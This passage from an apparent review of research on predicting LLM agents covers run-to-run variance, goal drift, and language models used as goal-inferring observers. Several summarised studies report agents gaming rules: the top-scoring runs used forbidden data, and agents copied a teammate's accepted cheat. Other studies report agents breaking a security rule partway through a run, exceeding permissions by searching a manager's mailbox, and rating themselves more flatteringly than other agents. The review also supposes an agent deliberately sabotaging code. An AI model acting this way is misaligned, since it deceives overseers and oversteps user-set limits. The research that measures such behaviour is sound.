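Small differences compound because the model reads its own earlier output. In two runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to the Paginator class in the Django web framework. Its reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and put the method in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and succeeded. An inverse planner that treated the choice of search as evidence of the agent's goal would have been interpreting noise. *SaaS-Bench* (2026)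 found the largest variation on tasks that span several applications, where runs have more chances to diverge.

Tool results also vary between runs, since fares change and searches time out. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, point out that this can make even a deterministic agent act differently from one run to the next. An observer who logs the tool results can account for this, because runs that received different results were in different states.

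In a long run, instructions can also get lost when the harness summarises the growing context. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) checked whether such summaries kept three rules, which banned copying a reference program, using the internet and submitting unoriginal work. On average, about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth.

### How much repeated runs differ

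*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested six models on 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender, and ran each task ten times. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so the models caused all the variation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between the sequences of tool names in two runs averaged 0.87, but the overlap in arguments was only 0.69. For vague requests, such as help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, the overlap in arguments fell to 0.52. This is another reason to forecast the tool and a broad class of arguments rather than the exact call.

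In 60% of the cases where runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps. But most of these tasks took only two or three calls, so there was little room to diverge later. Agents that used similar tool sequences each time were right in 90% of runs, compared with 61% for those that varied more. Part of this link comes from the scoring, because a run counted as correct only if the agent called all the necessary tools. An agent that sometimes skipped one would score lower on both consistency and correctness.

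Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, had four models answer 200 questions ten times each, using one tool to search for documents and another to read them. The average number of distinct action sequences per ten runs ranged from 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. Llama's runs diverged by the second step on about half of the questions, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5. The models were right 82% to 87% of the time on questions where they used one or two sequences, and 41% to 65% of the time where they used four or more. Question difficulty explains much of this gap. With difficulty held constant, the link between consistency and accuracy remained strong for Gemini 3 Pro, was weak for GPT-5 and Llama, and disappeared for Claude.

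A model can also be consistent and wrong. On 5.5% to 10% of questions, a model used at most two sequences and usually gave the wrong answer. Taking the majority answer from three runs improved accuracy by at most two percentage points. Mehta attributes this small gain to early wrong steps that commit a run to a bad path.

Coding agents vary too. *Before the First Edit?* (2026) reports that when an agent ran the same task twice, one run succeeded and the other failed 13% of the time for Claude Code and 14% for Codex. In *AgentLens* (2026), an agent ran 32 scenarios five times each. It always passed 15 of them, always failed one and had mixed results on the other 16. Effort varies even more than success. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), the longest of ten identical runs, measured by input tokens, typically used about 2.5 times as many as the shortest, so a single run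 is weak evidence of whether an agent prefers to finish quickly. Some newer models may be steadier, at least in their average scores. *EvoWeb* (2026) repeated a whole benchmark three times and found a standard deviation of 0.004 in the overall grade of Claude Fable 5, compared with about 0.025 for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6.

The most intensive study of a single task is *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026). Six combinations of model and harness each tried 52 times to improve a program that predicts flight delays. The typical standard deviation between runs of one combination was 0.0107 on the study's accuracy measure, while the best and worst combinations differed by only 0.0095 on average. When two combinations were compared on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

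Ten of the 312 runs, including the seven with the highest scores, broke the rules about which data the program could use. An observer could easily miss such behaviour, because if it occurs in 3.2% of runs, one needs about 92 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### Succeeding every time

A benchmark's average success rate doesn't show whether an agent can repeat its successes. In 2024, τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, introduced a measure called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If the agent succeeds in c of m recorded runs, the estimate for that task is

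pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from c. The benchmark score is the average over tasks. For example, an agent that succeeds in eight of ten runs has an estimated pass^3 of 56/120, or 47%.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks in one attempt but on only 25% in all eight attempts. This result, usually cited as evidence of unreliability, also shows that the chance of success differed greatly between tasks. If GPT-4o had a 61% chance on every task, it would have succeeded in all eight attempts on only 2% of them. Bjarnason's team found the same pattern in a newer coding agent based on Devstral-2, which solved 63.5% of tasks in one attempt and 49.1% in all five attempts. Equal chances on every task would have given 10%. A forecast of 61% for every retail task would therefore have been calibrated overall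 but poor for most individual tasks.

Current models are still very unreliable on some tasks. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tested agents on analytical tasks that require deciding whether to go ahead, divert or stop. On the "divert" tasks, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero, and the best, GPT-5.6-luna, reached 11%. On the "stop" tasks, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled the share of tasks it solved at least once, so it solved each task either every time or never.

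For predicting behaviour, pass^k leaves out too much. An agent that books the same wrong flight every time scores zero, and so does one that fails differently each time, although the first is far easier to predict. Abichandani and colleagues instead compare the actions in two runs, t steps after they start from the same situation:

divergence = E[ Σ γᵗ × d(aₜ, a′ₜ) ]

Here d is 0 if the two actions are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 if the relation is unclear, and γ gives later steps less weight. When the researchers trained agents to keep this number low, the agents' progress through tasks varied less between runs in seven of eight tests.

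### Bias and variance in errors

A system that competently pursues the wrong goal should fail in much the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to ask whether AI failures look like the pursuit of a wrong goal or like inconsistent behaviour that serves no goal. They usually gave a model each task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

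error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average response and the correct one, and variance measures how much its responses scatter around that average. The researchers' main measure, error-incoherence, is the variance divided by the total error.

For coding tasks, they scored each unit test as 1 if the agent's code passed and 0 if it failed. If the code passes a test in 80% of runs, the error is 0.2, of which bias² is 0.2² = 0.04 and variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the error-incoherence is 0.8. If the code passes in 20% of runs, the error is 0.8, the variance is still 0.16 and the error-incoherence is 0.2. For a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so an agent that improves on that test scores as more incoherent.

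Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all models from 2025, on science questions, coding and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence was higher on tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Such tasks tend to be harder, so the researchers also split each task's runs into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was clearly more incoherent but similarly accurate. This doesn't show that longer reasoning causes incoherence, since a model may reason for longer because it is already confused. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

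Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were as incoherent or more so, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a curved surface. Making the networks larger reduced bias faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI's failures at complex tasks will probably resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

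The measurements don't fully support that conclusion, because bias and variance don't correspond neatly to having and lacking a goal. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a science question in every run has high bias, but probably because of a misconception rather than an unwanted goal. An unwanted goal can also produce variance. If an agent deliberately sabotaged its code in 20% of runs, its error-incoherence on the affected test would be 0.8, the same as for an agent that made an accidental mistake in 20% of runs. An agent that secretly favoured two airlines equally would also look inconsistent if it alternated between them.

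Hägele and colleagues also think their tasks involved little conflict between what developers intended and what they trained the models to do, and they expect bias to cause most of the error where the training objective is badly specified. Vaid's experiments on cheating may be closer to that case. After seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 96% of agents broke the same rule, so nearly all of that error was bias.

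### Goal drift in long tasks

An agent may also gradually stop following the goal it started with. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured this "goal drift" in a simulated investment firm. The system prompt set one of two goals, maximising profits or minimising the emissions of the companies the agent invested in, and the agent received news articles and emails in favour of the other. The drift score was how much smaller a share of its budget the agent invested in line with its assigned goal than in a run without this pressure.

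After 30 rounds, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to cut emissions. Telling agents to ignore everything except the assigned goal reduced drift significantly. In a harder version, agents had to pursue profit first and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never made an investment that counted as drift in 240 runs, though it sometimes failed to sell old holdings.

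To look for the cause of the drift, the researchers replaced the profit-seeking rounds with filler text of the same length, which produced much less drift. They then replaced the agent's earlier replies with meaningless sentences, and drift increased with the number of these sentences. This suggests that agents copy patterns from their own past behaviour, much as a model with a repetition parameter would predict, but most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

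*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under pressure alone, these models showed almost no drift over 30 rounds. But when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, many continued its behaviour, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. Someone who had seen only a model's own runs would have overestimated how reliably it kept to its goal.

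Some apparent drift came from the instructions. GPT-5 mini followed its goal imperfectly until the prompt stated that the budget included stocks it already held, and consistently after that. In another test, the researchers reversed the goal in the system prompt partway through a run. The models almost always followed either the old goal or the new one completely. A rational-agent model with one fixed trade-off between profit and emissions would describe these runs badly, because hardly any of them were close to the average of the two groups.

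Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, tested coding agents on more realistic work. The agents handled 12 requests in a row under a rule that favoured one value over another, while comments in the code contained arguments against the rule. In one experiment, the rule required GPT-5 mini to skip a security check to save time. The model followed the rule at first, but by the ninth request it broke the rule in all ten runs. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, GPT-5 mini showed little drift.

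GPT-5 mini may have had a preference for security from the start, or it may have treated the comments as evidence of what the company really wanted. A tester could give a fresh agent the code with all its comments but none of the earlier conversation. If that agent broke the rule immediately, the comments would explain the change better than the length of the run.

The newest study that uses the word "drift", *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), measures whether agents exceed their permissions rather than whether their goals change. It gave 13 models tasks that had a permitted route and a tempting shortcut that exceeded their permissions, such as searching a manager's mailbox for background when asked to draft an email. The most capable models overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. They were still pursuing the user's goal, and most of the overstepping consisted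 of collecting too much data early on. The study kept only tasks on which some test runs had overstepped, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work. An observer could have predicted much of this behaviour by assuming a constant goal and ignoring the limits on how the agent was allowed to pursue it.

### When three steps are one piece of evidence

When an agent behaves inconsistently between runs, an observer's forecasts become miscalibrated if they treat the steps of one run as independent. Suppose the booking agent chooses plan A, which leads to the cheapest flight, in 65% of runs and plan B, which leads to the earliest, in the other 35%, and keeps to its chosen plan throughout the run. An observer sees three steps that fit plan A in one run, then forecasts what the agent will do in a new run.

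Suppose the observer initially considers every frequency of A-like steps between 0 and 1 equally likely. After n independent steps that all fit A, the observer should forecast another with probability (n + 1) / (n + 2), which is 0.80 for three steps. But the later steps followed automatically from the plan, so the observer has seen only one choice, and the forecast should be 0.67.

The watched run has a 65% chance of following plan A and a 35% chance of following plan B. The chance that a new run follows the same plan is therefore 0.65² + 0.35² = 0.545, however many steps of the watched run the observer has seen.

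| Steps watched in one run | Forecast that a new run follows the same plan | Actual frequency | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.545 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.545 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.545 | 1.18 |

A coin-flip forecast would have a log loss of 0.69, so watching more of the run makes the forecast worse. Even the forecast of 0.67 is too high for this agent, because its runs are more evenly split than the observer initially assumed. An inverse planner that assumes a single fixed goal can do worse still. With equal priors and β = 3, it would assign goal A a probability close to 1 after three steps, and a probability of 0.95 to a new run beginning the same way.

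The forecast of 0.80 is too low for the rest of the watched run, because the agent always keeps to its plan. If half the test forecasts were about the same run and half about new runs, about 77% would come true. The observer would then seem well calibrated despite being wrong about both kinds of run, so a test should report results for the two kinds separately.

Average disagreement between runs wouldn't reveal the problem either. An agent that chose afresh at every step, with a 65% chance of an A-like action each time, would have the same score on Abichandani's measure as the agent that keeps to its plan, because two runs of either agent differ at any given step with probability 0.455. But two runs of the agent that keeps to its plan differ either at every step or at none.

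Real agents probably fall somewhere between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between steps in the same run, then R runs of n steps contain roughly as much information about the average as

R × n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent steps. With ρ = 0.5, ten runs of 20 steps are worth about 19 independent steps instead of 200.

### Three ways to model the inconsistency

An observer could suppose that the agent draws a goal at the start of each run. The probability of a run is then

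P(run) = Σ_g w_g × Π_t P(aₜ | sₜ, g)

where w_g is the share of runs in which the agent pursues goal g. In ordinary inverse planning, the probability of a goal expresses the observer's uncertainty about one fixed goal, so whatever the observer learns carries over to the next run. In this mixture, evidence from a run identifies the goal of that run, but the next one starts again from the weights w_g. The booking agent would have weights of 0.65 and 0.35. A mixture also suits the runs in which Menon and colleagues reversed the goal, since nearly all of them followed one goal or the other.

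Estimating the weights takes many complete runs of the same task. With ten runs, an estimate of 65% would have a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. With a hundred, the margin would be about nine. The observer also needs repeated runs of different tasks, because the weights may differ from task to task. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that an agent can behave consistently on one task without having a common strategy across tasks. Changing the fares would show whether A and B are different goals. If both plans lead to the same flight when that flight is clearly the best, they may be two ways of pursuing one goal.

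A mixture can't explain an agent that changes direction partway through a run. The observer can model this by letting the goal change with some probability at each step. If the agent switches between two goals with a 5% chance per step, the probability that it will have its current goal is 67% after ten steps and 56% after twenty, so forecasts for later steps should be less confident. Fitting this model requires long runs that contain several switches, with a record of the exact prompt at every step, including any summaries. Restarting the agent just before and just after an apparent switch also helps to show whether the new behaviour recurs.

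If a model allows the goal to change, every detour can be interpreted as a change of goal. This made the changing-goal model poor at predicting new routes in Baker and colleagues' experiments. Many agents also divide a task into subgoals, as *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes. A booking agent that stops searching for flights and opens the calendar has probably moved on to its next subgoal without changing its overall goal.

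The observer can also forecast the distribution of runs, for example that 65% will end with the cheapest flight and 35% with the earliest. This doesn't require a claim about when or why the agent chose a plan, but it requires many runs of every test task from the same starting point. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) does something similar for single steps. It samples 24 next actions from the same point with the full history and with a summary, then compares the two distributions. With 24 samples, an estimate of a true frequency of 65% has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points.

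The mixture and the changing-goal model can predict what the agent will do when the fares change, which frequencies alone can't show. Each model also implies a distribution of runs that a tester can compare with the real one. The mixture is the better one to try first because it needs fewer assumptions about timing, unless the logs show that agents often change direction partway through a run.

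## Language models as the observers that infer goals

A mixture model needs a list of possible goals, and in most of the studies so far a researcher wrote it by hand. For the booking agent, the researcher would have to anticipate every reason for preferring a flight and the effect of every tool, then repeat this work when somebody connects the agent to a new website. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* that inverse planning depends on hand-written rules for how the environment works and how agents act, and that these rules rarely hold outside controlled settings.

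A language model has learned from text about many kinds of task, so it can propose goals and likely actions in situations that nobody has modelled. It can do the whole inference itself or supply the parts that a researcher would otherwise write.

### Language models that supply goals and likelihoods

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) describes a hybrid method called LAIP. A language model reads a description of the setting and writes about 20 hypotheses about what the agent prefers. At each step, it considers what the agent can see and do, and estimates, in a separate call for each hypothesis, how likely each action would be if that hypothesis were true. When the agent acts, an ordinary program updates the probabilities of the hypotheses with Bayes' rule. The language model's estimates replace the planner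 and the Boltzmann rule of classical inverse planning.

In the main test, a scripted agent walks between rooms that contain three restaurants, and can see only from certain rooms whether a restaurant is open. It passes an open Chinese restaurant, walks on until it can see that the Japanese one is closed, and goes back to eat Chinese food. This suggests that it likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. LAIP, using GPT-4o, gave this ranking a probability of 48.4%. GPT-4o gave it 1.2% when asked directly and 11.9% when told to think step by step. ReAct and Reflexion, two general methods for prompting a model to reason, became more confident that the agent preferred Chinese food, the food it ended up eating. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the agent turned back anyway, LAIP gave the ranking only 0.3%.

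Over ten such paths, LAIP's probabilities correlated at 0.94 with those of a hand-written Bayesian model. With six other language models, the correlation was at least 0.55. None of the seven produced a significant correlation when asked directly, and some of the smaller models did much worse when they had to do the Bayesian arithmetic themselves. But the hand-written model assumes that the agent takes an inefficient step only 1% of the time, and the scripted agents behaved accordingly, so these results don't show how well LAIP would work on an agent that often makes mistakes.

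Gelpí and colleagues also tested LAIP on a benchmark in which a person searches an apartment for an object and the observer has to say which one. LAIP with GPT-4 was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 34.0% for GPT-4 alone and 74.0% for human observers. When the person had a false belief about where things were, LAIP's accuracy fell to 46.6%, below the 68.0% of an earlier inverse planner that used a specially trained language model. This weakness is a concern for observing LLM agents because they often act on outdated or incomplete information.

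Only one of their experiments inferred an LLM agent's preferences. In it, Gemma 2 played Alice, an office worker who chose something to eat in four scenes. In three of them, illness or a lack of options kept her from the foods she liked. LAIP gave a total probability of 37% to two of her true preferences, Thai and Indian food, whereas the language model alone gave them 5% and mostly concluded that she liked plain or comfort food. With only one character and four meals, this is more an illustration than a test. LAIP's success with scripted walkers may not carry over to tool-using agents, since AutoToM, a similar hybrid, named the right tool only 5% of the time in Jha and colleagues' household simulator.

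Alice's actions were free text, so LAIP compared each one with six actions it had generated in advance and weighted those six by how similar their wording was to hers. This could easily go wrong with a booking agent, because "books the cheaper flight with one stop" and "books the more expensive flight with no stops" are worded similarly but suggest different goals.

### Language models that write the agent and its world

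*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes LIRAS, a system in which a planner works out which actions serve which goals. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, first turns the written instructions into an environment model in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. The environment model lists the types of object, the facts that can be true of them, and what each action requires and changes. The language model then writes an agent model, which covers the possible goals and rewards, the costs of actions and what the agent can see. It also converts each video frame into a PDDL state, one grid square at a time, and the system works out the agent's actions from the changes between frames. Finally, an inverse planner based on the one by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues calculates the probabilities of the possible goals.

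The researchers tested LIRAS on scripted agents in grid worlds. Some agents walked to food trucks, some crossed alien terrain to collect packages, and some needed keys to reach one of four gems. The table gives the correlation between each system's answers and people's average judgements. The system in the third column wrote the same kind of models as LIRAS, but Gemini then answered the questions itself.

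| Task | Gemini alone | LIRAS without inverse planner | OpenAI o3 | LIRAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks: beliefs | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Food trucks: desires | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Terrain: value of packages | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| Terrain: cost of walking | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Each key opens one door | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Each door needs two keys | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
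| Keys are reusable | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Keys open doors of another colour | 0.12 | −0.11 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Two players work together | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The inverse planner accounts for most of LIRAS's advantage over Gemini. The stronger model o3 matched or beat LIRAS on several tasks without an inverse planner, but was less dependable. In one example, an agent walks towards a distant key. If keys work only once, people think the agent probably wants gem B. If keys are reusable, the same key would also let the agent reach gem A, so people consider the two gems about equally likely. LIRAS made the same adjustment, while o3 and the other models still favoured B.

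Like the scores in Baker and colleagues' experiments, these scores measure agreement with people, not whether the inferred goal is right. The instructions also spelled out every permitted action. An LLM agent's tool definitions similarly describe its actions, but a language model would still have to guess what a flight search will return. LIRAS discards generated models that fail to run, but one that runs can still contain a wrong rule, and the inverse planner would then infer the wrong goal from the agent's actions.

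### Choosing a goal from a list

Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, tested how well language models recognise goals without the help of a planner. They used four standard planning domains: stacking blocks, delivering packages by truck, running a dock with robots, and an easy campus problem with two possible goals. Each prompt contained the PDDL rules, the starting state, the candidate goals and between 10% and 100% of the actions in a plan. Planning software, not LLM agents, generated the observed behaviour.

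The models had to give each goal a probability. The researchers counted an answer as correct if the true goal was the most probable or tied for first. They compared the models with a "landmark" method, which takes the actions that every plan for a goal must include and counts how many have already happened. The table gives averages over all the problems.

| Observer | Correct, 10% of actions | Correct, all actions | Goals in first place, 10% | Goals in first place, all |
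|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark method | 44.8% | 98.8% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 96.9% | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 78.5% | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 44.8% | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 24.5% | 0.1 | 0.3 |

GPT-OSS made good use of additional actions, and GPT-5.4 made some use of them. Qwen often returned an empty or garbled answer. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o relied on its prior knowledge of the domains and failed to incorporate the evidence. That seems a little too strong, because GPT-4o put fewer goals in first place as it saw more actions. Random lists of the same length would have contained the true goal about 32% of the time with a tenth of the actions and 18% with all of them, so GPT-4o's lead over chance more than doubled. In the dock problems, however, it was no better than chance even when it saw the whole plan.

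GPT-OSS, a small open-weight model, surprisingly beat GPT-5.4, perhaps because it reasoned more. It produced about 7,000 to 11,000 tokens per problem, compared with about 1,200 for GPT-5.4 and 900 for GPT-4o. The required format put the probabilities before the explanation, so a model that didn't reason beforehand had to score the goals almost immediately. Giving GPT-5.4 a larger reasoning budget would show how much of the gap is due to the amount of reasoning.

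The models answered with probabilities, but the paper reports no log loss or calibration error. It does describe overconfidence in the models' explanations when they had seen few actions. For example, GPT-4o once settled on a single goal when several others fitted the evidence equally well.

A language model can also invent goals when it has no list of candidates to choose from. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) asked language models to name all of a person's goals in planning problems, given only some of those goals, and reports that some answers included goals the person didn't have. Accuracy varied little with problem size, even between problems with about 93 possible actions and ones with 1,071.

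### The assumption that people are rational

An observer also has to judge how often agents make mistakes. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) asked five language models to predict people's choices between two gambles, such as a certain $5 or a 50% chance of $10, in 9,831 problems. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always choosing the gamble with the higher expected value, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices. The study's error figures imply that GPT-4o predicted the higher-value gamble in about 97% of problems, while people favoured it in about 74%.

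Reasoning still made the predictions better overall. GPT-4o's correlation with people's actual choices was 0.61 with reasoning and 0.48 without it.

Liu and colleagues then reversed the task, asking models to compare 47 choices between bundles of sweets and judge which ones showed a stronger liking for a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.95 with a rational-agent model's and at 0.97 with people's, since people also tend to assume that others choose rationally. A person who checked GPT-4o's account of an agent's goals might therefore agree with it even when it was wrong. LIRAS's scores call for caution for the same reason, because they are measured against human judgement.

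To see how the bias would affect goal attribution, suppose the booking agent wants either the cheapest flight or the earliest, with equal odds, and picks the flight that serves its goal 74% of the time. After it books the earliest flight once, the probability that it wants the earliest is 0.74. An observer that expects it to choose correctly 97% of the time would put that probability at 0.97 and forecast a 94% chance that it books the earliest flight again. It would actually do so 62% of the time, which gives the forecast an expected log loss of 1.13, worse than the 0.69 of a coin flip. If the agent wanted the cheapest flight but missed it on the second page of results, the observer would still be 97% confident that it wanted the earliest.

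LAIP is exposed to this bias because a language model supplies the probability of each action. In LIRAS, a formula sets the agent's error rate, which a researcher can adjust. With either system, it would be better to estimate the error rate from runs where an experimenter chose the agent's goal.

The models in Liu and colleagues' study are now old. A newer test, *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025), had 28 models play a guessing game in which perfectly rational players all choose zero. Twenty-one chose lower numbers when told their opponents were AI models than when told their opponents were human, and nearly all of those 21 went lower still, on average, against opponents described as like themselves. This suggests that they expect AI models to play more rationally than people, though the game doesn't establish whether AI models do. If the same expectation carries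 over to goal inference, a language model would be even more likely to read a mistake as deliberate when an LLM agent makes it than when a person does.

### Predicting what another agent will do

*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) separated inferring an opponent's beliefs from using them. GPT-5.4 played repeated hide-and-seek, in which each player picks one of two actions and the seeker wins if the actions match. Its opponents were scripts, so the researchers knew the exact probability of every move. Some of the scripts updated their beliefs about the other player by Bayes' rule.

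When GPT-5.4 had the opponent's rules, it calculated these probabilities to within 0.001 at 96% of the points tested. When it had only the history of play, its forecasts were typically off by about 25 percentage points. Asking it to state the opponent's beliefs first didn't reliably improve the forecasts, and the stated beliefs were less accurate than a constant guess. In a small test where the researchers supplied the correct beliefs, GPT-5.4 identified the best reply 96% of the time, up from 67%. This favours hybrid systems, in which the language model works out what follows from a goal or belief and a separate calculation infers which one the agent has.

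Besides the airline tasks described earlier, Ji and colleagues tested how well models predict the tool calls of agents that answer questions by searching. Qwen3-4B correctly predicted 25.3% of its own next searches, compared with 14.7% for the best smaller model. The newer Qwen3.5-4B predicted 27.4% of its own, compared with 16.2% for the best smaller model. Every other model tested was smaller, so the agents' higher accuracy could reflect either self-knowledge or greater general ability. A different model of the same size would have been a fairer comparison.

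Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, included the missing comparisons, though they predicted rates of behaviour rather than single actions. They measured how often 12 models did things such as giving in to a user's pushback or breaking a policy, under many conditions. They then tested several ways of predicting which conditions would produce the highest rates. The table gives average correlations over nine evaluations, or eight for the two methods that use a model's past rates.

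| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Model describes itself, given a summary of the situation | 0.04 |
| Model describes AI agents in general, given the same summary | 0.16 |
| Model predicts itself from its own past rates | 0.19 |
| Another model predicts it from the same past rates | 0.28 |
| Model predicts itself from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
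| Model predicts AI agents in general from the same questions | 0.28 |
| Average measured behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

The models seem to have been fairly good at predicting how AI assistants behave, but poor at predicting how they themselves differed. Asking about "you" also made their answers more flattering. Where a high rate was harmful, the models' estimates from a summary were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The three frontier models were not detectably better at predicting themselves than the smaller ones. This is consistent with the poor match between self-reported and fitted costs in the medical experiments.

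The other models' average predicted the behaviour of tool-using agents less reliably. On two evaluations based on τ²-bench, a successor to the τ-bench customer-service tasks, its correlations with a model's behaviour were −0.09 and 0.38. Models' predictions of their own behaviour were no better overall, with correlations of 0.11 and 0.22, even when the model saw the opening of each task. Models differed widely on these evaluations, so an observer would have had to study the particular agent to predict it.

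Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model might predict its next answer better than its general tendencies because it can partly repeat the computation that produces a single answer, while no single computation contains how often it behaves a certain way across many situations. However, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) found in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* that models had only limited skill at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change even a single answer. Training improved their predictions, but the improvement didn't consistently seem to come from special access to their own decision process.

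An agent's explanation of its behaviour may not help an observer predict what it will do. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), five models, ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, predicted how a Qwen model would respond to altered inputs. Reading Qwen's explanation of its original response did not improve their predictions. After Qwen was trained to explain itself better, its explanations helped the weaker observers but misled the stronger ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

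To predict a model's decisions, it may be more useful to ask it about the world than about itself. Smolin and Wilder predicted the strongest models' decisions from the probabilities those models stated. Their predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. The result comes from single decisions without tools, but it suggests that someone trying to predict the booking agent should ask how likely the connecting flight is to arrive on time, rather than which flight the agent would book.
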